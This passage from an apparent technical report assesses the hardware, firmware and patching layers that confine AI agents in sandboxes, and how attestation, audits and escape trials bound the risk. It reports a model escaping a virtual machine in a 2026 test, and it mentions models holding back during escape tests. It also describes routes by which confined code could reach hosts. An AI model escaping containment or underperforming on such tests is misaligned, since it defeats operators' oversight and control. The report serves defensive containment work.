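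The August fixes that AhnLab lists include one for a buffer overflow in Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches. The flaw could allow code execution and was in the code for LLDP, a protocol that neighbouring devices use to identify themselves. LLDP messages normally travel only one link, so the most likely attacker would be a machine connected directly to the switch.

### The August 2026 flaws in UFM

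NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) lets administrators monitor and configure an InfiniBand network from one place. *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed ten flaws in UFM Enterprise and the DGX Spark computer, five of them in UFM. Nobody had confirmed any exploitation or published attack code.

| Flaw | Component | Problem | Severity |
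|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24170 | Web interface | Improper authentication | High, 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-24169 | Plugin management | Code injection | High, 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-24167 and CVE-2026-24168 | User management and diagnostic tools | Command injection | Medium, 6.8 each |
| CVE-2026-24166 | Session management | Hard-coded cryptographic key | Medium |

For the worst flaw, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) reproduces a description in which the attacker is an authenticated user, but the accompanying CVSS vector lists the privileges required as "none". Until NVIDIA resolves this contradiction, an operator should assume that no login is necessary. The vector also places the attacker on an adjacent network, so the risk depends partly on which machines can connect to UFM's web interface.

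The plugin flaw required only a low-privileged account, according to INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-24169* (2026). INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-24166* (2026) lists information disclosure and extra privileges as the possible effects of the hard-coded key. A key built into software is usually the same for every customer, so changing passwords doesn't replace it. Confined code doesn't need to contact UFM, so the operator can block that access with a firewall rule even before installing the fixes.

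### Network cards with their own operating system

Some network cards are small computers. NVIDIA's BlueField cards run Linux on their own processors, and AWS's Nitro cards also take over work from the host. The cloud operator can put its firewall and tenant rules on the card, where they stay in force even if an attacker takes over the host. This helps containment, because an attacker who escapes a virtual machine doesn't automatically control the network.

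Simpler cards can also serve several guests by giving each its own virtual network card. In both designs, the physical card separates the guests' traffic and the IOMMU separates their memory. Many cards can encrypt traffic as well, but the operator has to set this up.

A BlueField card loses its advantage if the host can reconfigure it. NVIDIA offers a mode that restricts the host's control, and the reviewer should ask whether this mode is on. In 2025 NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23256, a high-severity BlueField flaw that let an attacker bypass authentication and change the configuration. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reports that the attacker needed local access to the card's management interface.

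More fixes for BlueField and the related ConnectX cards followed on 28 July 2026, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). The host software that manages these cards also needs updates. Dell's *DSA-2026-108* rates the impact of a flaw in that software, CVE-2025-23263, as high for PowerEdge servers. These notices barely explain how the flaws work, and outsiders have published much less research on the cards than on the Linux kernel. AWS publishes even less about its Nitro cards' firmware.

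### How one flaw can affect many machines

A hypervisor flaw normally exposes the guests on one host, so an attacker has to repeat the attack on each additional host. A fabric manager configures the whole network from one place. An attacker with administrator rights there could move a server into another tenant's partition, even if the software on every server were patched and working as designed.

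Management controllers create a similar risk because operators buy servers in large batches. Thousands of controllers may run the same firmware, use the same administrator password and be able to reach one another over a shared network. NVIDIA warns that a compromised controller could give an attacker lasting access to "an entire fleet of devices".

The table compares how each link separates tenants and what outsiders can learn about it.

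| Link | What separates tenants | Encryption | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | The IOMMU and access controls in PCIe switches | Optional, with IDE | Three flaws in the encryption standard |
| NVLink | Partitions that Fabric Manager sets in the switches | Blackwell and later, with confidential computing | Very little |
| InfiniBand | Partition keys and memory keys | Normally none | Supplier bulletins and some academic work |
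| Ethernet with RDMA | Virtual networks and memory keys | Optional, with MACsec or IPsec | Supplier bulletins and some academic work |
| Smart network cards | Rules on the card, and the IOMMU | Optional | Mostly brief supplier bulletins |

### Separate networks and single tenants

A separate management network is the most useful protection for its cost. It puts controllers, switch management ports and fabric managers out of reach of ordinary workloads, which blocks the remote route to most of the flaws above. It works best with dedicated ports and rules that stop controllers from contacting one another. It doesn't close the internal link between a host and its controller, and it doesn't help if an administrator's laptop connects to both networks. The operator can test the separation by trying to reach every management address from a machine like the one that runs the confined code, and by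 repeating the test after a controller has lost its settings.

In arrangement C, the management network has to be inside the isolated area. The cluster isn't isolated if the servers' management controllers are on the company's office network, even if the servers themselves have no internet connection.

Giving each tenant its own fabric makes partition flaws much less important, because no other tenant's machines are on the network. This is expensive because jobs on one fabric can't easily use spare GPUs on another. The operator's storage and monitoring systems may also share the fabric, and they need protection from the confined code even if there are no outside customers.

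Many agents don't need a fabric. In arrangement A, an agent that writes and tests GPU programs can often work on a single GPU, so the operator can leave out InfiniBand and put the card in a server without NVLink. In arrangement B, the confined code needs only an ordinary network connection to the gateway.

### OpenBMC and Caliptra

OpenBMC is an open-source system for management controllers. An operator with enough expertise can read its code, remove services it doesn't need and build a corrected version without waiting for the server's maker. The operator can use that version only if the hardware accepts firmware the operator has signed.

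Open code hasn't prevented serious flaws in OpenBMC. Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296* describes how crafted IPMI messages could bypass the login in version 2.9 and give an attacker full control. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports that runZero disclosed another critical login bypass in OpenBMC's IPMI code in September 2026. Operators could have avoided the faulty code by building OpenBMC without IPMI, but those who installed the standard version and never inspected it would have gained very little from the code being open.

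Caliptra is a security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed for manufacturers to build into processors, GPUs and other chips. It helps establish which firmware a chip has started and protects the keys that sign evidence of this. Its hardware design and firmware are public, so outsiders can examine a component that manufacturers have usually kept secret. Caliptra doesn't find flaws in the firmware it identifies, and a manufacturer's chip may differ from the published design. Operators can't add it to existing servers, so it is mainly something to ask about when buying new ones.

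## Using attestation and confidential computing

Caliptra and similar security blocks record which firmware a chip has started. A reviewer also needs measured boot to extend that record to everything that starts afterwards, and remote attestation to let someone outside the machine check it.

### Measured boot, step by step

Measured boot relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if even one bit of a file changes. Many servers keep them in registers on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can add a hash to one of these registers but can't set the register to a value of its choice.

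1. When the server resets, the register holds zeros. The first code to run hashes the firmware and adds the result to the register.
2. The firmware hashes the boot loader, adds that hash and starts the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same for the kernel or hypervisor.
4. A verifier, a program on another machine, sends a random number. The chip signs the register's value together with that number, using a private key that should never leave the chip.
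5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the register with the expected value.

Adding a hash means combining it with the old value and hashing both. If H is the hash function and F, B and K are the firmware, boot loader and kernel, the register takes three values in turn:

R₁ = H(0, H(F)), then R₂ = H(R₁, H(B)), then R₃ = H(R₂, H(K))

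An altered boot loader changes R₂ and therefore R₃. It can't hide the alteration, because the firmware recorded its hash before it ran. The random number prevents an attacker from resending an old report.

Nothing measures the first code that runs at boot, so manufacturers usually put it in memory that nobody can rewrite. Measured boot also doesn't stop any code from starting, unlike the signature checks on GPU firmware. If no verifier checks the measurements, an altered kernel runs as usual.

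### A valid report from a flawed version

Suppose an operator approves version 7 of a hypervisor and puts its hash on the list of expected values. In March a server starts version 7, and its attestation report matches the list. In June a researcher finds that version 7 has always had a flaw that lets a guest escape. The server's June report has the same measurements as the March one, so it still passes. It fails only after the operator removes version 7 from the list.

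The report is still useful in June because it shows the operator exactly which servers need the fix. But someone has to judge which versions are safe in order to write the list, and the signature doesn't help with that.

### Confidential computing on processors

Confidential computing combines attestation with memory encryption. Intel's version for virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so the hypervisor can't read its contents, though it still schedules the machine and assigns it memory. Intel's older system, SGX, protects part of a single program.

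In TDX, the hypervisor has to send many of its requests to the TDX module, an Intel program that runs in memory the hypervisor can't access. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues reviewed the module for Google in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). They list the hypervisor, the host's operating system and firmware, and other virtual machines among the parties the module has to withstand. The module doesn't guarantee availability, because the host can always refuse to run the guest.

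The guest can request a signed report of its initial contents and settings. The report also includes security version numbers for the module and other Intel components, which a verifier can compare with required minimums.

### Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA added confidential computing to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the feature works only with a CPU that has its own confidential computing system, such as TDX or SEV-SNP. The host passes the GPU through to a confidential virtual machine, whose driver sets up encryption keys with the GPU. Data then crosses PCIe encrypted, and the GPU decrypts it in a region of its memory that the host can't access.

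The card's attestation key depends on a secret that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. Each attestation report contains 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with NVIDIA's reference values for the installed driver and firmware versions.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory and that the newer B100 does. Encryption slows inference. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured about 21% extra delay for a 7-billion-parameter model and 27–30% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

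### Which side it protects

Confidential computing protects a guest from its host. Containing an AI system means protecting the host from its guest.

| | Confidential computing | AI sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted party | The host's software and administrators | The code in the guest |
| What needs protection | The guest's memory and state | The host, its other guests and the network |
| Typical failure | The host reads or alters the guest | The guest reads or controls the host |

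Running an agent in a confidential virtual machine confines it little more than running it in an ordinary one. The processor's address translation limits what the agent can reach in both cases, and the encryption mainly protects the virtual machine's contents from outsiders.

Confidential computing can make containment harder. An operator can no longer monitor an agent by inspecting its memory from the host, and the agent can more easily interfere with monitoring software inside the guest. Confidential computing also adds code that a hostile guest can attack. Version 1.5 of the TDX module has 34,862 more lines than version 1.0, according to Swidowski and colleagues, and one of the flaws they found was in code that handles requests from guests. CVE-2026-53360 is a similar flaw in the Linux code that supports SEV-SNP.

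### Where it still helps

An operator gets more containment by putting the agent's neighbours in confidential virtual machines. If the agent escaped and took over the host, it could shut those neighbours down but would find only encrypted data in their memory. A service that holds passwords for several sandboxes is a good candidate.

Confidential computing could also protect model weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists weights, prompts and training data among the things its system protects, including on a customer's premises. In arrangement B, this could keep the weights on the GPU machines secret even if someone had compromised the host. It wouldn't help against a flaw in the serving software, which runs inside the same protected machine and has to use the weights unencrypted.

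Attestation can also show an outside party, such as an auditor or a regulator, what a server is running. The gateway in arrangement B would suit this well because it is small enough for the auditor to read its code, build it and compare the hash with the attested one. But the operator being audited has physical access to the server and could tamper with the hardware that attestation relies on.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

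Two groups of researchers published three attacks in 2025 that show how much physical access matters. Each attack uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Memory type | Systems broken | Cost of the device | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Up to about $1,000 | False attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Altered or replayed encrypted memory |
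| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation keys |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, and a group from Leuven and Birmingham developed Battering RAM (Keysight, 2025). Battering RAM's device passes the start-up checks because it behaves normally while the server starts, then turns malicious later. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

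In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the WireTap research to newer servers and took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for software that has no protection. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and brief physical access. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase and that the attacker has to connect it only once.

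The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's check without attacking a GPU. NVIDIA's reports weren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so they could present a genuine report from a card in a different computer while running the work without protection.

All three attacks exploit a design choice in server processors, which encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. Encryption that varied each time would resist the attacks but slow down a server with terabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change this design on current processors.

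Confined code can't plug in a device, so these attacks hardly affect whether an agent can escape. They matter for the other uses because an insider could steal weights, and an operator who wanted to mislead an auditor would have the physical access and administrator account that TEE.fail requires. An auditor who relies on attestation should therefore also know where the server is and who has physical access to it. Some services now accept only processors in known locations, which helps if the people running those locations are independent of the operator.

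### The manufacturers' positions on physical attacks

Intel does not intend its systems to withstand these attacks, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the newest one did not change this position. A spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the cost of owning a server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on SEV-SNP and rules out any mitigation.

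NVIDIA was less definite. It told Goodin that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. The point about physical controls is reasonable, but the appeal to TDX is weak because TDX is one of the systems that TEE.fail broke.

Organisations have often been less careful in their marketing. Goodin found NVIDIA material that promised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and similar statements from more than a dozen other organisations. Specialists also describe the limits differently. Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's threat model includes attackers with physical access to the host and excludes only sophisticated methods such as opening the chip package. A reviewer should ask the supplier to state in writing which physical attacks its claim covers.

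### Flaws that need no hardware

An attacker who controls the host's software has sometimes been able to break confidential computing without special equipment. AMD's microcode flaw, CVE-2024-56161, allowed this. Gu and colleagues also cite four papers from 2025 on attacks against SEV-SNP, including RMPocalypse and Heracles, and two from 2025 and 2026 on attacks against TDX. Most of these attacks assume a malicious hypervisor. One exception is BadRAM, an earlier attack from the Battering RAM team that used equipment costing $10, according to SecurityWeek.

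Intel's most serious recent flaw is CVE-2025-30513, a time-of-check to time-of-use bug in the TDX module with a severity score of 7.9. TDX 1.5 lets operators move a running virtual machine from one server to another, and a malicious host on the receiving end could gain full access to the virtual machine's memory. The attack worked only on virtual machines whose owners had allowed such moves. Intel published the flaw on 10 February (Intel, 2026) and announced more TDX module flaws, again rated high overall, on 11 August (Intel, 2026).

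### What the reviews of TDX found

Google found CVE-2025-30513 during a five-month review with Intel in 2025, along with four lesser flaws that could leak the TDX module's memory. The review was the third of its kind to be published. Google Project Zero (2023) reported 10 confirmed vulnerabilities in version 1.0 before its release. Intel scored the worst of them at 9.3, according to SecurityWeek. Intel also published a review of version 1.5, conducted jointly with Microsoft, that lists at least six vulnerabilities.

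These audits provide better evidence than exists for most layers under a sandbox. The reviewers had the module's source code and Intel's help, and in 2025 Google could also test its ideas on a working machine. Google and Microsoft rent out confidential virtual machines, so they have a strong reason to look for flaws, but they also benefit if customers trust the result.

The audits have gaps as well. Intel didn't give Google the source code for MCHECK, a complex program that checks the processor's configuration before TDX starts. Google also excluded from its audit attacks that infer a guest's secrets from its pattern of memory accesses. The TDX module is written in C, and Swidowski and colleagues argue that a memory-safe language such as Rust would have prevented several of the flaws they found.

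The dates of the 2025 review show that the version 7 example can happen in practice. Google found the flaws in the latest production release in the middle of 2025, and Intel supplied fixed modules between September and December. Intel planned to wait until after the announcement in February 2026 to start the process that makes older versions show up as outdated in attestation. A customer who checked a server in the autumn of 2025 could therefore have received a valid report showing a module as fully up to date when it had a known serious flaw. Intel and Google delayed because cloud companies needed months to test the update.

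An attestation report shows whether a virtual machine's settings allow it to move between servers. Google had never turned this feature on for its customers, so they could use the report to confirm that CVE-2025-30513 didn't affect them.

Another weakness, found by Swidowski and colleagues, is that if an operator updates the processor's microcode while the server is running, reports don't reflect the change until the component that signs them restarts. The guest is not then notified that it should request a new report. A verifier should ask for fresh reports at regular intervals instead of relying on the one from start-up.

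### What NVIDIA leaves undocumented

Outsiders know much less about NVIDIA's system. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how it works from patents, the open kernel modules and their own measurements on an H100. Even the division of work inside the card is unclear, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents attribute attestation to different security processors.

Confidential mode blocks the host from most of the card's control registers. The researchers read the whole 16-megabyte register space and found that 1,042 locations, about 0.02%, still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of the registers do, so nobody outside the company can say whether the exposed ones matter.

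The researchers also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the card. The card and driver encrypt the contents of commands sent to the GSP, but not the information that organises the queue. A malicious host could watch the queue's activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers couldn't assess the route that CUDA programs use, which carries the model weights and user data, because the software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

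These leaks give the host an advantage over the guest, so they don't make it easier for an agent to escape. They do weaken the case for using a confidential GPU to protect model weights from a compromised host.

### Reading a valid report

An attestation check can fail even when no one has tampered with the machine. NVIDIA warns that Hopper cards can fail attestation after a legitimate memory repair if the driver is older than r550.127.05. Operators need a procedure for investigating failures, because staff who see frequent false alarms may start to ignore alarms.

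The table sets out what a reviewer may conclude from a report that passes.

| Claim | Does a valid report support it? | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The server started the listed firmware and software | Yes, if nobody has stolen a signing key | The server's location and who has physical access |
| The server has the latest fixes | Only if the verifier requires them | The verifier's minimum versions and when they last changed |
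| The software has no serious flaws | No | A proof, an audit or test results for that version |
| Nobody has taken over the software since it started | No | Monitoring and regular restarts |
| The GPU in the report is doing this work | Not by itself | Evidence that ties the card to the virtual machine |
| Confined code can't reach the host | No | Evidence about the hypervisor, drivers and settings |
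| The operator isn't running something else on other servers | No | An inventory that someone independent has checked |

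## Weighing audits, bug searches and patching

Attestation doesn't show whether the software a server runs is secure, and only a few components have a proof of correctness. For everything else, the evidence is that people looked for flaws, fixed the ones they found and installed the fixes. The strength of that evidence depends on who looked, how thoroughly and how recently.

### What each kind of search examines

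In a code audit, specialists read a product's source code and design for a fixed number of days and report the flaws they find. They can notice mistakes in logic that automated tools often miss, such as privileged code that trusts a file from a container image. But a result of "no critical findings" could come from an audit in which two people spent a week examining only the login page. A reviewer assessing the sandbox needs the full report to check which version was audited, which parts were left out and what kind of attacker the auditors assumed. Many audits assume an outside attacker on the network, but a sandbox has to withstand attacks from code already running inside it.

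A fuzzer runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, then vary the inputs that reached new code. Engineers usually add checks that stop the program at the first memory error, because many such errors don't cause a crash by themselves. Fuzzing can miss a flaw if no input reaches it or if the program does something harmful without crashing. An ordinary fuzzer would probably have missed all three Container Toolkit escapes, since none involved memory corruption.

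A bounty programme pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It attracts people with different skills, who often test the product as it really runs. But the company sees only the reports, so it can't tell whether fifty experts tried and failed or no skilled people were interested. A time-limited contest with published rules, like Vercel's, gives a reviewer more evidence than a standing programme with unknown participation.

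Certification checks a product against a written list of security functions and assumptions. Under the Common Criteria, the supplier usually drafts this list. A higher assurance level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product has stronger protections. Some operating systems have been certified on the assumption that their users aren't hostile, which no sandbox can assume. Suppliers also cite SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, but these mostly cover a company's procedures and don't involve searching its code for flaws.

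| Method | What a clean result supports | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | These people found no serious flaw in this scope and time | The full report, the exclusions and the days spent |
| Fuzzing | The inputs tried caused no error that the checks could detect | The code reached, and whether input came from the guest's side |
| Bounty programme | Nobody submitted a valid report | The rewards, the rules and the number of active participants |
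| Certification | The listed functions passed the laboratory's checks in one version | The list of functions, the assumptions and the exact version |

A security fix also creates a version that the auditors or the laboratory never examined. The operator should still install it, because a certificate gives little assurance when the certified version has a known escape.

### How much a run of failed escapes proves

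Repeated trials are one of the few kinds of test that give a number. Suppose testers ask an AI model to escape from a sandbox n times, and it fails every time. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

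After 300 clean trials, the bound is therefore about 1%. But if the true rate were 1% and agents made 10,000 attempts in use, about 100 would succeed. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials.

The trials also have to resemble real use. An hour-long test is a poor guide to an agent that runs for a week. Three hundred runs with the same prompt may all fail for the same reason, such as the model never examining one of the devices, so they carry less information than 300 independent trials. If the model refuses the task or holds back, its failures are not evidence about the sandbox.

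### Why the bound fails against a stronger searcher

The success rate p depends on the searcher as well as the sandbox. A newer model might find a flaw that the older one always missed and succeed in most of its attempts in the same sandbox. The 300 clean trials with the older model put no upper bound on the newer model's success rate, and another 3,000 wouldn't either.

A stronger searcher can find many vulnerabilities even in well-tested code. Firefox's developers had been fuzzing it and paying bug bounties for many years. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

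*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes an August 2026 test at Trail of Bits in which a model got past a virtual machine's isolation. The model used disclosed flaws first, then flaws whose fixes the Linux distribution hadn't shipped, and finally new ones. Its first attempt crashed the host instead of escaping cleanly.

An operator should therefore repeat escape tests whenever a markedly stronger model appears, before using the sandbox to confine it. The same goes for audits and fuzzing, although an old audit keeps some value if it led the developers to remove a whole class of error.

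### The search in 2026

AI has made bug searches more effective very quickly. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. FIRST's mid-year forecast was around 66,000 for the whole year, according to Trend Micro (2026).

Most of the rise came after the spring. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. According to Dontje (2026) in *There's only so much code*, Microsoft published about 100 security advisories each month before June and 1,415 in October.

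Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new CVEs to AI-assisted searching. That is an estimate, because many CVE records don't mention how the flaw was found. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished CVEs and the growing amount of software.

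Attackers have exploited only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck puts it at a steady 1.4% or so, and the rate among the AI-discovered flaws was almost the same, at 14 of 1,061. According to Dontje, the number of CVEs rose 105% over a year, while the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose 37%. Only three of Microsoft's 975 September advisories concerned flaws under attack.

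Those figures help a company decide what to patch first, but they are much less useful for judging containment. They count attacks that somebody noticed, mostly by people who choose targets for money or espionage. Code trying to escape a sandbox would target whatever lies between it and the host. A flaw in a rarely used virtual device may be worthless to a criminal gang but still be enough for an escape. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends weighing a flaw by the organisation's own exposure and the possible damage as well as by exploitation. Of these, exposure should come first when assessing a sandbox.

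### From a finding to a fix

A discovered flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it, and fixes have not kept up with discoveries. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and records some of the results in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger as of 2 November, when it listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

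The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic (2026) puts the total reported to maintainers at 5,087, so about one in eight had a patch. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or about one in 16, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The share has doubled since then, but the number of reports without a patch has roughly tripled.

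Some of those reports don't describe real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 examined so far, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity, while VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but only for the 6,376 findings that outside security firms reviewed, about 17% of the total.

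The model also tends to exaggerate severity. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and has an interest in a striking story, but these numbers come from Anthropic's ledger.

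The bottleneck is the number of people available to review and fix flaws. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and that a serious bug took about two weeks on average to fix.

If an operator tells a reviewer that it has scanned its own sandbox with a frontier model, the reviewer should ask how many findings people confirmed, how many they fixed and how long the oldest unfixed one has been open. The list of unfixed flaws also needs protection, and the confined system should have no way to read it.

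### How long a layer stays exposed

Once a fix exists, the operator still has to install it, and ordinary delays add up quickly. Suppose one layer, such as the GPU driver, needs four serious fixes a year and the operator takes 14 days to install each one. If these periods don't overlap, the layer is exposed to a flaw that already has a public fix for 4 × 14 = 56 days a year, or about 15% of the time.

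If the sandbox depends on six such layers, and their exposed periods are independent, the chance that all six are up to date on a given day is 0.85 to the sixth power, or about 38%. At least one layer is therefore exposed about 62% of the time.

| Days to install each fix | One layer exposed | At least one of six exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 7 | 8% | 38% |
| 14 | 15% | 63% |
| 30 | 33% | 91% |
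| 87 | 95% | Almost always |

The last row uses a real median delay of 87 days, which is how long Moody's found organisations take to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Poireault (2026) reports the finding in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. An operator of a sandbox for dangerous systems should patch far faster.

Halving the delay from 14 days to seven halves the exposure of each layer. But if AI-assisted searching doubles the number of serious fixes to eight a year, the operator has to install each one within seven days to keep that exposure at 15%. This calculation counts separate updates rather than CVEs because one installation can fix many flaws, so the 114 flaws in NVIDIA's September bulletin didn't create 114 separate periods of exposure.

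The operator can also pause the confined workloads until the fix is installed. This nearly eliminates the exposure, even if installation takes a month. Few businesses would accept the interruption, but it is a realistic policy for a research sandbox that runs a few experiments a week.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is the time before a fix exists. It starts when the supplier releases a fix, but the flaw may have been in the code for years, as PwnEscape's was. Even an operator who installed every Linux update on the day it came out was exposed to that flaw for all those years. The 15% is therefore a lower limit on the share of time that a layer has a serious flaw.

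Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, analysed 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and found that 12.9% were under attack on or before the day of publication. The median gap between publication and confirmed exploitation was 272 days. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports a much shorter delay, based on data from the security company Rapid7. The results probably differ because Heaton also includes older flaws and uses the date when exploitation was confirmed, which can be long after an attack begins. Rapid7's figure is safer for planning, since Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to turn published patches into working attacks.

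Secrecy also protects an unfixed flaw less than it used to. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different searchers now find the same flaw more often. From January 2027, Anthropic will give suppliers 30 days instead of 90 before publishing high-severity and critical flaws, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. It will also share full technical details just 30 days after a patch is available. An operator who took 87 days to install such a patch would run software with a publicly explained flaw for almost two months.

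Treating the layers as independent is also a simplification. Many operators update several layers in the same monthly maintenance window, so the layers tend to be out of date together. The 63% is therefore too high, because more of the exposed days coincide. Two layers are also more likely to be exposed at once, which is worse for a design that relies on one layer holding when another fails. Two particular layers would both be exposed about 2% of the time if their exposed periods were independent, and 15% of the time if their updates always coincided.

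The calculation also counts every serious flaw as one that confined code can reach, which can overstate exposure. In arrangement B, confined code may be unable to reach a GPU driver flaw during the whole time it is unpatched. The calculation can also understate exposure, because an incomplete fix leaves a layer exposed after the operator has recorded it as patched. A reviewer should therefore redo the calculation with the operator's own dates and include only the layers that the confined code can reach.

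### Two readings of the flood

Dontje's article argues that AI is working through a finite backlog of mistakes in old code. If developers fix what the models find and use the same models to check new code, the number of new flaws should eventually level off and fall. If that is right, 2026 will be an unpleasant year but will leave the layers under a sandbox safer than before.

The flood also shows how much earlier searches missed. APNIC says many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. But the Linux flaws that let guests reach the host were in closely examined code, so current models may also be missing many flaws, and a stronger model could find many more in the same code.

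A rising count of CVEs fits both readings, so it can't show which is right. Repeated searches of the same code would be more informative. If developers fix everything a model finds and the same model then finds very little, few of the flaws it can find remain. A stronger model can then search the repaired code. If it also finds little for the same effort, that supports the finite-stock reading, but a large new batch of serious flaws would show that the first model had exhausted only the flaws it could find.

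The overlap between independent searches can also give an estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a version of a driver and another team finds 80, including 40 that the first team found. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its 80 flaws are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 200. Together the teams found 140, leaving about 60. If they shared only four flaws, the same reasoning would give a total of 2,000. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, and it can't account for flaws that neither team's methods could detect.

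Public data on how often separate searches find the same bugs is still poor. VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which fits Anthropic's remark that bugs are being rediscovered more often. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some of the rise may come from record-keeping. The ledger also doesn't show how much effort other searchers spent on the same code.

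Knowing the age of each flaw would also help. If most new findings are in code from before 2026 and few are in recent code, developers are adding fewer flaws than they remove. If recent code has as many flaws per line, new flaws are replacing the ones removed. Suppliers could publish the ages without revealing how any flaw works.

The evidence so far differs by component. The curl reports suggest that a small, carefully maintained program may have few serious flaws left for current models to find. The Linux host kernel is much larger and changes constantly, and its 2026 record gives no sign yet that its flaws are running out. For closed GPU firmware, a reviewer has to ask the supplier for the number of serious flaws found each month, the effort behind each search and the strongest model used.

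## Extending proofs with AI

A proof can show that no flaws are left, for the code and properties it covers, which searching for flaws can't do. Until recently, though, proofs took too much work for anything except small, stable programs. The first functional-correctness proof of seL4 took roughly 11 person-years for about 10,000 lines of C. In the autumn of 2026, several teams used AI to write far larger proofs in weeks or months, which raises the question of whether drivers, hypervisors and firmware could be proved correct too.

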